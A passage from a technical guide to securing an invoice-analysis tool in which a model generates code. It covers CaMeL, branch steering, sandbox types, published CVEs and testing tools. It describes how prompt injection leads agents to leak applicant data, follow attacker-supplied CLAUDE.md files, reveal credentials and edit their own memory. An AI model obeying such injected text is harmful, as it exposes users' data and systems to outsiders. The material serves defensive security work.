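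Part of the loss occurs even without policies. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with no policies on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. It lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write code for a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the team first had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because the programs it generates are longer than ordinary tool requests.

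The low attack rates are weaker evidence for CaMeL than they seem, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo even without it. Attackers who revised their text still broke the same model on most tasks in the browser tests described earlier. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that its design prevents the data from changing the plan, whatever the attacker writes.

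### Exactly what the guarantee covers

Untrusted text that never reaches the model writing the program can't add an operation to the program or change the order and conditions the model wrote. Security researchers call this *control-flow integrity*. Untrusted text can still change the values those operations receive. As Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, these include the values that decide which branch of the program runs.

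Foerster and colleagues call the deliberate misuse of this *branch steering*. Their agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, and its plan includes closing any cookie notice it finds. An attacker disguises an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it. The attacker doesn't need to inject an instruction, because the plan already tells the agent to click on cookie notices. In the question tool, a program might set aside invoices that `classify` labels as disputed, and a supplier could word an invoice so that it gets that label.

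The more branches a plan has, the more choices an attacker gets. Foerster and colleagues' plans for controlling a computer averaged about 40 branches, against fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 101 computer-use tasks, on which branch steering succeeded 89.5 per cent of the time against a plain two-model agent. The attack never succeeded when the system fixed in advance which parameters and destinations each branch could use, and the agent kept 97 per cent of its usefulness on ordinary tasks. For a program that emails suppliers, this would mean fixing the possible recipients before the program reads the first invoice.

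The guarantee also depends on what the program does with the text. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions exactly. In Garby and colleagues' tests, CaMeL without policies sometimes solved this task by writing a loop with a branch for each available tool. The program then interpreted the untrusted text as commands, so the file's author could choose which tools ran. A reviewer should look for this pattern, and for the simpler version in which a program passes a description to `eval`.

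Handing text to another agent can have the same effect. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the database, a coordinating agent had the records summarised and put the summary into a written request, and a third agent carried out the request. An instruction hidden in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The third received it as part of its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. To prevent this, the researchers used the same remedy as for code injection. They split each request into text that may not contain anything derived from tool output and a separate set of named values that the receiving planner can use but not read. Across five models, this reduced successful attacks from 0.2 per cent to none.

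*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs for agents that follow a fixed plan. The proofs compare an agent with an otherwise identical one whose model never obeys untrusted text, and count as a leak only what the second agent would not reveal. An injection causes no such leak if, at or before the first untrusted read, the system permanently withdraws every tool that the injected instruction could call. Withdrawing the tools after the read is too late because the model may act in between. The main proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the attacker sees only the agent's messages, not their timing.

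Dongol shows that, in the two-model pattern, an injection can corrupt only the quarantined model's answer, but that answer can depend on everything the model was given, including secrets. The launcher should therefore give `classify` one description and nothing else. The proofs cover leaks but not other kinds of harm.

### Leaks from retries

A program written before the model has seen the data will sometimes fail, and the usual response is to show the model the error and ask for a new version. Garby and colleagues criticise CaMeL because its retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Each new attempt is therefore treated as free of untrusted influence, even though the model has seen error messages from the previous one. CaMeL censors these messages, but there is no formal guarantee that this is enough.

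Retries can also reveal secrets. Whether a policy blocks an attempt may depend on a secret value, so each attempt can leak one yes-or-no answer about it. One answer is usually harmless, but a loop that keeps retrying can leak the whole value.

The researchers also found a leak in the labels. Suppose a program sets a variable to "high" and then changes it to "low" only if a secret bank balance is below some limit. If the balance is above the limit, the change never happens, so CaMeL doesn't label the variable as secret. The program may then send it to anyone, which reveals that the balance is above the limit. A model that has read no hostile text is unlikely to write such a program by chance, but a reviewer can't treat the labels as complete.

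Garby and colleagues' agent first runs each draft of its program on artificial data, where error messages can't contain an attacker's text. It corrects the program until it works, and only then runs it on the real data. Using GPT-5.2 with its protections on, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Two of 1,296 attacks across three models succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent is less strict than CaMeL in one respect, because the model may approve particular uses of untrusted data while writing the program.

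The question tool can easily copy the practice run. A programmer makes up fifty invoices, including credit notes, an empty description and a name with an apostrophe, and the model is allowed to see any errors they cause. If a program works on these invoices but fails on the real file, the launcher should pass the case to a person.

Nikolaou and colleagues offer another safe kind of feedback. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks a plan before anything runs against rules about the order of events, such as a rule that no one may disconnect a computer without approval. If the plan can break a rule, the checker finds a sequence of steps that does so and gives it to the model to guide repairs. This feedback comes from the plan and the rules, not the data. The checker simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

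### How untrusted text gets back to the model

Most failures of this design are likely to be small conveniences that someone adds later. *Metadata-Driven AI* lists previews, printed values, error messages and intermediate results among the ways data normally reaches a model during analysis. These are the ones to look for before and during the writing of a program:

| Route | How a supplier's text gets in | Remedy |
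|---|---|---|
| Column names | The launcher copies the headings from a supplier's spreadsheet | Neutral names such as `col_1`, with meanings from the company's own list |
| Sample rows | A developer adds real records to show the format | Invented records in the same format |
| File names | An attachment keeps the name the supplier gave it | Names that the launcher chooses |
| Error messages | Python includes the value that caused the error | A code from a fixed list |
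| Pasted request | An employee copies a supplier's email into the question | A separate box, whose contents the launcher stores as data |

Column names are easy to miss because developers think of them as part of the program. The company chose the names in the invoice file, but if employees can upload a supplier's price list, the supplier wrote the headings, and a heading has room for a sentence. There seems to be no published test of injection through column names, but a model reads a heading in the same way as any other text. Replacing the headings with neutral names such as `col_3` removes the supplier's text, but the model then can't tell which column contains prices. An employee or a quarantined model can supply the meaning by choosing from a list such as "price", "quantity" and "date".

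Sample rows should be written from scratch, because a real record with only the names and amounts replaced still contains the original description, which is where an injected instruction would be.

Even a careful design can let in untrusted text through file names. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) fix a coding agent's permissions before it reads any file. A separate model call proposes the permissions from the user's request and the project's file names. In their tests, an injected action took effect in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three looser arrangements. But anyone who names a file can put text in front of the model that proposes the permissions, and the researchers did not test this attack. The question tool avoids this problem because the launcher always uses the name `invoices.json`.

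Error messages are the most likely route in practice. If a program tries to convert the text "12 boxes" to a whole number, Python's message includes "12 boxes", and a supplier could have written something longer. A small wrapper inside the sandbox can turn errors into numbers:

```
CODES = {KeyError: 11, ValueError: 12, TypeError: 13}
try:
    runpy.run_path("/app/question.py", run_name="__main__")
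except Exception as error:
    sys.exit(CODES.get(type(error), 19))
```

The launcher reads the exit code, translates it into a sentence the company wrote, such as "a value had the wrong form", and ignores any number not on its list. The launcher can save the full message in a log for a programmer, as long as nobody pastes the log into a model.

An error code can't contain an instruction, but a supplier may still be able to trigger a particular code. If a strange description makes every program fail with code 12, the model may write a program that skips any record it can't process, and the total will then leave out invoices even though nobody asked for that. This is another reason to retry only on the practice data. Dongol also counts a refusal that appears in an error message or log as something an attacker may observe, so suppliers should not see the codes either.

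The pasted request is the hardest to prevent, because the design treats whatever the employee types as trusted. Willison warned in 2023 that the two-model pattern offers no protection if someone tricks a user into pasting in hostile text. An employee may also paste it in innocently, by copying a supplier's email and asking, "Is this right?" If there is a separate box for pasted text, the launcher can save the email as another input file and tell the model only that the file exists. A quarantined model can then extract the invoice number and the disputed amount, which the launcher checks like any other fields.

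Strict formats can also help when the privileged model needs outside material to write the program, such as the documentation of an unfamiliar library. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model reduce the documentation to a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The privileged model doesn't get the explanations and examples, but an injected instruction could reach it only in the form of a function name.

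## Limiting what the running code can reach and what comes back

A model that has read no supplier text can still write a harmful program if it misunderstands the employee's question or if the employee has pasted an attacker's words into the question. The sandbox therefore has to limit the damage the program can do, and the launcher has to carefully handle whatever the program leaves behind.

### Which kernel does the program talk to?

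A program must make a *system call*, a request to a kernel, for almost everything it does outside its own memory, such as opening a file or a network connection. If the host's own kernel handles these calls, a flaw in that kernel may let the program take over the machine, even if the launcher has set every permission correctly.

bubblewrap produces a *restricted process*, an ordinary program to which the host's kernel applies extra rules. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a newer tool of this kind, which limits file access and filters system calls without administrator rights. A container uses the same kernel but comes packaged with its own libraries. gVisor, from Google, adds a layer to the container that answers most system calls itself and makes a smaller set of calls to the host. A *microVM*, or small virtual machine, runs a complete second kernel. An attacker who takes over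 that kernel must still break out of the software that runs the virtual machine.

*WebAssembly* is an instruction format that browsers and some server programs can run. Developers have compiled the Python interpreter to it, and a program running in that interpreter can use only the files and functions that the surrounding software passes in.

| Kind of sandbox | What separates it from the host | Approximate start-up time | What it suits |
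|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Rules in the host's kernel | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Reviewed scripts and many short runs |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network, on the host's kernel | 195 to 300 ms (Docker) | Reviewed scripts that need particular libraries |
| Container with its own kernel layer | A program that answers most system calls | 200 ms (gVisor) | Generated code where virtual machines are unavailable |
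| MicroVM | A second kernel on virtual hardware | 100 ms (Firecracker) | Generated code that outsiders may influence |
| WebAssembly on a server | A runtime that supplies only chosen functions | 16 ms (wasmtime) | Generated code that needs little beyond standard Python |
| WebAssembly in a browser | The browser's sandbox, on the user's computer | 2.7 s (Pyodide, measured outside a browser) | Charts and sums on data the user may see |

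The times come from different machines, so small differences mean little. The times in the first four rows are from Wang and Zheng, who describe measurements only for Sandlock and Docker. The lower Docker figure and both WebAssembly figures are from *Comparison to Alternatives* by Pydantic, which sells a competing product. The 16-millisecond figure applies only if the interpreter has already been compiled for that machine; compiling it from scratch takes about 340 milliseconds.

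Start-up time hardly matters for the question tool, because the employee has already waited for the model to write the program. It matters more for a coding agent that runs dozens of commands a minute.

Each additional system call that reaches the host's kernel gives an attacker another place to look for a flaw. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, counted the different calls that reached the kernel while Python loaded pandas and numpy. A container used 62, gVisor 41 and Firecracker 13.

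MicroVM products differ in how secure they are, though. Firecracker ran behind a filter that permits only 55 system calls, while another microVM product, microsandbox, had no such filter. The self-hosted version of E2B, a sandbox built on Firecracker, installed a Firecracker version that its developers had not updated for 399 days. A company should therefore check which version a product installs, as well as whether the underlying project has fixed its flaws.

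The totals script can stay in bubblewrap, since it is short and someone has reviewed it. A microVM is better for the question tool if that tool runs unrestricted Python. Wang and Zheng, who built a restricted-process tool, still recommend a microVM for hostile code from many customers. Cloud providers also use microVMs. Amazon runs Lambda and Fargate on Firecracker, according to *SideKernel* (2026).

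Running the sandbox on a separate machine can limit the damage if a program escapes. A program that escapes from a local container reaches the machine that runs the application, while a remote machine may hold nothing else of value. A commercial service provides this separation, but the invoices then leave the company's network, and Pydantic found that one such service took about 1.5 seconds to create a sandbox and run one line of code. The company can get the same separation by setting aside one of its own machines for sandboxes.

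### Running the program in the employee's browser

In December 2024, NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* proposed sending generated Python to the user's browser and running it there with Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly. A malicious program then can't reach the server or other users' sessions, and the company running the application needs less computing power.

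For the question tool, this means the invoice file goes to the browser too, so it must contain only records the employee is allowed to see. Pyodide also lets Python call JavaScript, so unless the developer prevents it, the program can do whatever other scripts on that page can, including sending requests to the company's server under the employee's login. The company should serve the page from a separate domain and set a policy that blocks outgoing connections.

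Pyodide gives much less protection on a server, where there may be no browser around it. n8n, a platform for automating office tasks, ran users' Python in Pyodide on a server. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68668*, a user allowed to edit workflows could run commands on the host with all the rights of the n8n process. Version 2.0.0 fixed the flaw.

### Why wrapper code needs a separate process

Many applications put generated code inside a *wrapper*, a few trusted lines that switch on the restrictions, run the code and collect its result. If both run in the same interpreter, the generated code can change the wrapper.

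In Dify versions 1.1.0 to 1.1.2, the JavaScript wrapper applied the sandbox's restrictions from within the interpreter that also ran the submitted code. OSV's *CVE-2025-3466* (2025) explains that this code could replace global functions, such as `parseInt`, which normally turns text into a whole number, before the restrictions took effect. If a wrapper calls a replaced function during setup, the replacement runs with the wrapper's full rights. In Dify, those were root rights, so an attacker could reach secret keys and servers on the internal network. Version 1.1.3 fixed the flaw.

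In JavaScript, a function declared at the top level of a script exists before the script's first line runs, so placing the submitted code at the bottom of the file offers no protection. Encoding the inputs in Base64, as Dify did, doesn't help either, because the submitted code is supposed to run.

Python has the same weakness. A generated program can replace `json.dump` or `sum` for all other code in its interpreter, much as NVIDIA's demonstration against PandasAI altered the filter's own list. The error wrapper in the previous section, which turns exceptions into exit codes, shares an interpreter with the generated program, so the program could bypass it and exit with code 12 at any time. That does little harm, because the launcher accepts only the listed numbers and treats them as unverified reports. NVIDIA's browser example also pastes generated code into a Python wrapper, but that wrapper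 only converts a chart to JSON, and the browser confines the code.

Code that enforces a limit or checks a result should therefore run in a different process. In the `bwrap` command for the invoice run, the mounts, the network restriction and the memory limit are in place before Python reads the first line of the program. An advisory from n8n's developers, reproduced in Corgea's *n8n has a Python sandbox escape*, similarly recommends running users' code in a separate container alongside the main application, so that the code does not share the application's memory.

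### What to deny

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, sorts its controls into mandatory and recommended ones. The red team wrote it for coding agents that work on a developer's machine inside a project directory, the *workspace*. Most of the controls carry over to the question tool:

| Control | Status | In the question tool |
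|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to approved destinations | Mandatory | No network at all |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Only `/out` is writable |
| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | No program loads settings or code from `/out` |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | The sandbox contains only Python, the program and its input |
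| Sandbox everything the agent starts | Recommended | SQL and chart drawing run inside too |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | A microVM |
| Ask a person about every exception, every time | Recommended | No exceptions during a run |
| Supply only the secrets a task needs | Recommended | None |
| Discard or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | A new sandbox for each question |

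The company should treat the limit on what the program can read as mandatory, because NVIDIA's mandatory controls stop a program from sending stolen data over the network but not from putting salaries in its answer to the employee. The guidance also leaves responsibility for wrong or manipulated answers to the user, so a company could follow all nine controls and still get a September total that omits supplier 118.

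**Network access.** If a program needs a few outside services, the launcher should block everything else. Name lookups need a rule too, because looking up a web address sends the name to other servers, and a program can hide data in that name. Allowing an IP address may allow too much, since an attacker's service can share the address with the intended one. Sandlock can also restrict web requests by host name, path and request type. Sandboxes and their network filters had flaws in 2026. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports one in a widely used product. The company should not rely on a filter alone to protect a secret the program doesn't need to read.

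**Credentials.** Developers often store passwords and access tokens in environment variables to keep them off the disk. This is reasonable if only the company's own code runs in that environment, but generated code can print every environment variable with one command. In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, NVIDIA reports that it also found tokens in command histories and project files. Even when NVIDIA's team could not open a network connection, it could often get an agent to reveal credentials in the chat.

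If a program needs data from a protected service, such as exchange rates, the launcher should fetch the data beforehand and write it to a second input file. A program that must contact the service itself should get a token that covers one task and expires soon afterwards.

**Other users' files.** NVIDIA's team found agents that held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. The question tool would have the same fault if the launcher wrote every invoice to the input file regardless of who asked. If a manager may see only the Leeds office's invoices, the file should contain only those. The launcher takes the employee's identity from the login because anyone could type a false identity into the question.

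**Configuration files.** A program that can't run a command on the host may still be able to write a file that another program later executes. Shells read a start-up file when they open, and coding assistants read instruction files and run *hooks*, commands tied to certain events. NVIDIA therefore wants these files protected even inside the workspace, and even if the user approves the change. In the invoice system, nobody should start a Python program from the results directory, because a file there called `json.py` might load in place of Python's own `json` module.

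**State from earlier runs.** Reusing a sandbox saves time, but one program can leave behind altered libraries or copies of invoices that the next program can reach. The launcher can prevent this without a start-up delay by preparing several sandboxes in advance, using each for one question and then destroying it. NVIDIA also accepts rebuilding the sandbox on a schedule, such as weekly, but that suits a developer's own virtual machine better than a service shared by many employees.

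People who are asked for approval often may start granting it without checking, as can happen with CaMeL's policies. NVIDIA also warns against saving approvals, since an attacker could later use a permission that someone granted for a good reason. The question tool can avoid both problems by refusing every exception. If legitimate programs keep failing because they need a missing file, a programmer can add it to the input after a review.

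### Bringing the result back

The program's output is as untrusted as the text that may have influenced it. After each run, the launcher should:

1. wait until every process in the sandbox has ended;
2. open only the file names it chose before the run, refusing links and anything that isn't an ordinary file;
3. reject a file that exceeds the size limit;
4. parse the file as plain data, with the same strict settings as for the model's replies;
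5. check the fields, types and ranges;
6. copy the checked values to a new record and delete the results directory;
7. encode each value for the place where it will appear.

For the September question, steps 4 and 5 might look like this, with `result` holding the bytes read from the file and `records` the invoices given to the program:

```
answer = json.loads(result, object_pairs_hook=no_repeats,
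                    parse_constant=no_constants)
if type(answer) is not dict or set(answer) != {"cents", "count"}:
    raise ValueError("unexpected fields")
if any(type(value) is not int for value in answer.values()):
    raise ValueError("not a whole number")
if not 0 <= answer["count"] <= len(records):
    raise ValueError("impossible count")
if abs(answer["cents"]) > sum(abs(r["amount"]) for r in records):
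    raise ValueError("impossible total")
```

The code compares types exactly because Python treats `True` as a kind of whole number, so `True` would pass a looser test. The last two checks catch some ordinary mistakes, such as adding the same invoices twice, but only if the error is large enough. The launcher should treat any exception here as a rejection, including the one Python raises for very deeply nested data. Dify limits nesting to five levels before passing a result on.

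The plain format in step 4 is essential. The smolagents library can run generated Python on a remote machine, and its code for reading the results accepted pickle data. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) reports that an attacker could use this to run code with the rights of the account running the service. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* now describes JSON as the default and advises developers to turn pickle on only for an environment they fully trust. An environment that runs generated code doesn't meet that condition.

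No program on the host should open the result automatically. This includes document previews, virus scanners that unpack archives and spreadsheet programs that recalculate on opening. If the answer needs a chart, the generated program can return the data points and a reviewed script can draw it. Returning an image would be riskier, especially an SVG, which can contain scripts.

Encoding before display matters even for a short answer. If the result includes a supplier's name and the web page inserts it into HTML without encoding, the browser treats any tags in the name as part of the page. An image tag is enough to leak data, because the browser fetches the image from whatever address the tag gives, and that address can contain invoice amounts. The data then leaves through the employee's browser, even though the sandbox had no network access. Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text,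 also allows images. The page should therefore show results as plain text, or use an encoder that leaves `<` and `&` visible as characters.

### The file transfer in Semantic Kernel

A file transfer can undo a working sandbox, as in CVE-2026-25592, which Microsoft disclosed together with the flaw in the hotel search. Semantic Kernel includes a plugin that runs generated Python in an isolated cloud container. Two helper functions move files between the container and the host, and they have to run on the host because the program in the container can't reach the host's files.

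In the .NET version, a developer had marked the download function, `DownloadFileAsync`, with the attribute that offers a function to the model as a tool. Microsoft calls this an accident. The framework then sent the model a description of the function and all its parameters, including `localFilePath`, the host path where the file is saved. The function wrote to any path it received.

An attack needed two tool calls, and a prompt injection could cause both. The first ran code that created a file in the container, which was what the plugin was for. The second downloaded that file to the host's Windows Startup folder, so it ran on the host at the next sign-in even though the container's isolation held.

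In both the Python and .NET versions, the upload function accepted any path on the host, so an injected instruction could copy a private key into the container, where generated code could read it.

Microsoft's main repair removed the attribute that exposed the download function to the model, so only the developer's own code can now call it. For those calls, the framework now works out the full path and checks that it lies inside a permitted directory. Uploads have similar protection, but developers have to switch it on. The repair is in version 1.71.0. For applications that can't upgrade, NVD's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) suggests a filter that intercepts calls to both functions and compares the local path with an allowlist.

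Removing the tool is a stronger measure than checking its paths. With a path check alone, the model could still overwrite any file in the permitted directory, and a check that calculates the full path from text alone can't detect a link to somewhere else. The launcher in the invoice system needs neither measure, because it picks both paths before the program runs and no model has a tool for moving files. If a generated program produces several files, it can number them, and the launcher can save them on the host under names it chooses.

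### When a model reads the result and writes more code

So far, the result has gone only to the employee, but some questions need more than one step. To answer "Why did spending jump in September?", a model might first compare the suppliers' totals, read the result and then write a second program about the supplier that stands out. The first program can be harmless and still return supplier 118's descriptions along with its total. The model then reads those descriptions before writing the second program, which leaves it as exposed to prompt injection as if a developer had put the records in the original prompt. Error messages can also return this text to the model, even while it is still writing the first program.

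The launcher can keep the text out by restricting the type of the result. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a system in which one model questions another that reads untrusted web content. The first model must specify which of five types of answer it expects: true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one of a list of options. For numbers, it must also set a minimum and a maximum, which leaves less room for a hidden message.

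In the question tool, the model would submit its first program along with the types it expects back. The launcher would refuse any type not on its own list, run the program and return something like "supplier 118, up 480,000 cents". That is enough for the model to write the second program. A supplier can still influence these values and draw the model's attention by sending a large invoice, but it can't use them to tell the model what to write next.

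Sometimes the next step depends on the wording of the invoices. There are three ways to deal with this:

- A quarantined model sorts the descriptions into fixed categories, as `classify` did for repairs, and only the category goes back. Jacob and colleagues place no restriction on the other direction, so the model that writes the programs can ask the reading model any question it likes.
- The launcher saves the text to a file, and the next program handles it there. The employee can then see supplier 118's descriptions in the final answer, although the model that wrote the program never did.
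- A person approves the text first. In the web-agent system, the user sees the question, the untrusted content and the proposed answer, and can approve, reject or edit it.

The third option, approval by an employee, should be a last resort. It ensures that someone sees the text before the model does, but a hurried employee may see nothing wrong with a sentence saying that supplier 118 is settled separately.

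If a model has already read free text, the launcher should write any further program in a *fresh context*, a new conversation that contains only the employee's question, the company's description of the data and the checked values. Telling the model to ignore what it read earlier is not enough, and a summary by the same model can repeat an instruction hidden in the text. A fresh context is somewhat less convenient because it omits anything the model had worked out that can't be expressed as a number or a category.

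If an employee also wants the answer explained in a paragraph, a model can write one after the last program has run, as long as the model has no tools and the launcher discards its conversation afterwards. Supplier text could still distort the explanation, so the page should show the calculated figures separately, taken directly from the launcher's record.

Steps that act on the outside world need different rights from steps that read invoices. If the question tool emails suppliers about unclear invoices, one program could read the invoices without network access and return the relevant supplier numbers. A second program could send those suppliers a fixed message without access to any invoice. Sandlock supports this split by giving each stage its own file and network rules, which the kernel enforces. As Wang and Zheng point out, these rules limit what each stage can do but not what it passes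 on. A manipulated first stage could still name the wrong suppliers, so the launcher has to check the values passed between stages.

Saved results need the same care if the model can look them up, because a description stored today can influence a program it writes weeks later. NVIDIA's red team got agents to edit their own memory and instruction files, which made the team's later requests look authorised. The model should be able to look up only numbers, dates and categories from earlier runs, and generated programs should not be able to write to the store it reads from. The launcher can keep the descriptions in a separate archive that employees can search but no model can read.

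## Testing and reviewing the whole arrangement

Suppose the company asks a reviewer to approve both versions of the invoice system before employees start using them. The reviewer has to trace where the model's output goes and check that every safeguard along the way works on the machines that will run the system.

### Following model output to the functions that act on it

The reviewer lists every place where the application calls a model, then follows each reply until the application discards it or passes it to a function that executes code, loads an object or module, writes to a file or database, or sends data elsewhere. This takes a few minutes for the totals script: the launcher checks the reply and writes the values to `invoices.json`, the script adds them up, and a web page shows the totals. In the question tool, Python executes the reply by design, so the reviewer records what the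 sandbox lets it reach.

The reviewer should also trace backwards from each call to functions such as `exec`, `subprocess.run`, `pickle.load` and `open` to the source of its arguments. This catches routes that are easy to miss when reading forwards from the model's output, such as a nightly job that picks up saved results in code that has no reference to a model.

Automatic tools use *taint analysis*, which marks values from an untrusted source as tainted and works out which dangerous functions, or *sinks*, they can reach. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the replies from 97 known model interfaces as tainted and uses a language model to find the wrapper functions that developers write around those interfaces. It traces forwards from these sources and backwards from 236 sinks to find paths that connect them. A language model then removes paths where the prompt is fixed text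 or where a check along the way seems adequate.

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws, compared with 17 for LLMSmith, an earlier tool for the same task. In 4,772 public projects, TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 projects, 74 of them leading to code or command execution. The team reported 40 to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five when the paper appeared.

A reviewer should expect false alarms and gaps from a tool like TaintP2X. In the paper's breakdown of results, 36 of 114 reported paths were false. The paper lists four genuine paths among those the language model removed, but its count of genuine paths fell from 95 to 78 at that step, a drop of 17. The removed paths are therefore worth checking too. TaintP2X analyzes only Python code and can miss paths when a program chooses a function or module at run time.

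*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFuzz, a tool that avoids false alarms by running the application. It starts from a sink and uses the names of the functions leading there to write a plain-English request that should make the agent call those functions. If the request doesn't reach the sink, AgentFuzz rewrites it and tries again. Once a request does, the tool inserts a harmless marker, such as a command to print the number 1, and checks whether the marker arrives at the sink as code.

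AgentFuzz tested 828 sink calls in 20 popular agents and found 34 flaws, all of which the team confirmed were exploitable. The average run took about three and a half processor hours per agent, and the model cost at most $6.90, so a company could afford to repeat it before every release. The researchers then read a random sample of 83 calls that the tool had passed as safe and found one real flaw, in which the agent stored the attacker's text during one exchange and executed it during the next. If the sample is representative, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws in all, though an estimate based on one case is unreliable. A reviewer should check by hand anything that the application stores and uses later.

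Neither tool can determine which parts of a prompt influenced the reply, because a model has no source code to trace. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from the model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each token draws on earlier ones. In its sample of real applications, 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs pasted into prompts had no visible effect on the output. Sightline could rule out 44 to 66 per cent of these, while wrongly ruling out about 1 per cent of the inputs that did matter. That error rate is an average over ordinary calls, so it may not hold for an attacker's invoice. For a security review, it is safer to assume that everything in the prompt influenced the reply.

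### Flaws that depend on a model, and repairs that fail

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) manually separated flaws that involve a model's output from ordinary bugs in the same software. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components and kept 116 for their dataset, LiLCVE. An attacker needs the model's participation to exploit 41 of these, but not the other 75. Twenty of the 41 involve generated code or expressions, seven database queries, seven an agent's actions, four displaying the output and three parsing it. Just over half are rated critical.

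The team then tested five repair tools on the flaws, running each with four models where possible. A repair counted only if it blocked every variant of the attack and left the normal functions working. On average, the tools repaired 25.8 per cent of the 41 flaws, about 11 percentage points below their rate for the other 75. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22. Newer models would probably do better, but reviewers can learn what to look for from the failed repairs.

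One flaw let SQL written by a model create files through the database command `ATTACH`. The repair tool rejected any query containing that word, which also blocked harmless queries on a column named "attach". The developers instead made the database refuse the operation. In another case, a chat program displayed HTML from the model without cleaning it. The tool added cleaning to only one of the two routes a message could take, whereas the developers cleaned every message at the point of display. Reviewers should therefore check what else can reach the same vulnerable operation, and test a fix with ordinary input as well as hostile input.

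### One test for each measure

Ma and colleagues tested the repairs by replaying fixed malicious outputs instead of calling a live model, because they wanted to know whether the surrounding code would handle those outputs. The reviewer can do the same with a *stub*, a few lines of code that stand in for the model and always return the same reply. The launcher and sandbox should then behave the same way every time. Only the last test in this table needs a live model and many repetitions.

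| Measure | Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values stay out of the source text | Give the script an input file with the date `7 * 191` | The result has a total labelled `7 * 191` | The number 1337 appears anywhere |
| Validation | Have the stub return the eight sample invoices from the section on checking values | Two accepted, six set aside | Any other count, or one bad invoice stops the rest |
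| Read-only input | A program tries to change, delete and replace `invoices.json` | All three attempts fail and the hash is unchanged | Any attempt succeeds |
| Limited file access | Put a dummy file in the payroll directory and a dummy password in the launcher's environment | A program in the sandbox finds neither | Either one appears in the result |
| No network | A program contacts a test server by address and by name | Both attempts fail | The test server or the name server records a request |
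| Time and memory limits | A program loops forever, and another keeps requesting memory | The launcher stops both and the next run works | A process survives, or the host slows down |
| Restricted language | Have the stub return one program with a forbidden element and one that mentions Medieval Crafts | The first is refused and the second runs | Both run, or neither does |
| Result size | Place a 20,000-byte result where the launcher will read it | The launcher rejects it | The launcher accepts it or cuts it short |
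| Safe display | Return a supplier name with HTML tags for bold type | The page shows the tags as characters | The name appears in bold |
| No supplier text in the prompt | Put a unique nonsense word in every description and make one program fail | No prompt to the code-writing model contains the word | The word appears in any prompt, including a retry |
| Resistance to prompt injection | An invoice asks for totals rounded to the nearest hundred | The answer matches a total from a reviewed script | The answer is rounded |

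The date test deliberately skips the launcher's validation, which would reject `7 * 191` before the reviewer could see whether the script treats values as data. The oversized-result test likewise skips the sandbox's file limit, which would stop a program from writing the result. Reviewers should therefore run each test in a test copy of the system, where they can bypass the earlier measures and reach the one they want to test.

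An apparently blocked action also proves little if the test program never started, so the program should write a short message to the results directory before attempting the forbidden action. The reviewer should also run the network test once outside the sandbox, where the connection should succeed. Otherwise a mistyped address could make the connection fail even if the sandbox allows network access.

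Tests of resource limits are easy to leave out because nothing gets stolen when a limit fails. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) reports 36 flaws that let a user exhaust an agent's resources, in 16 of the 20 agents tested.

### Why the tests must run in the real environment

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injection in live GitHub workflows where AI assistants review proposed changes and sort issues. For each run, their framework creates a temporary repository, installs the real workflow and submits the attack as an outsider would. The team tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow. They tested 23 combinations of attack and workflow, with five runs each. The attack succeeded in 15 of them, and every provider was open to at least one serious attack.

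The worst attacks used instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, in which a project's owners tell the assistant how to work. The workflows copied these files from the proposed change, so an outsider could supply them. Excluding attacks that only increased costs, six of nine models refused every instruction placed in a description or issue, but seven followed instructions in such a file. Testing only with hostile descriptions would therefore have made most of these systems look safe.

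The researchers also ran attacks in three existing benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. They compared the predictions with live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In the live runs, 14 succeeded and 55 failed. The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Real successes it missed | False negative rate | False alarms | False positive rate | Agreement with live results |
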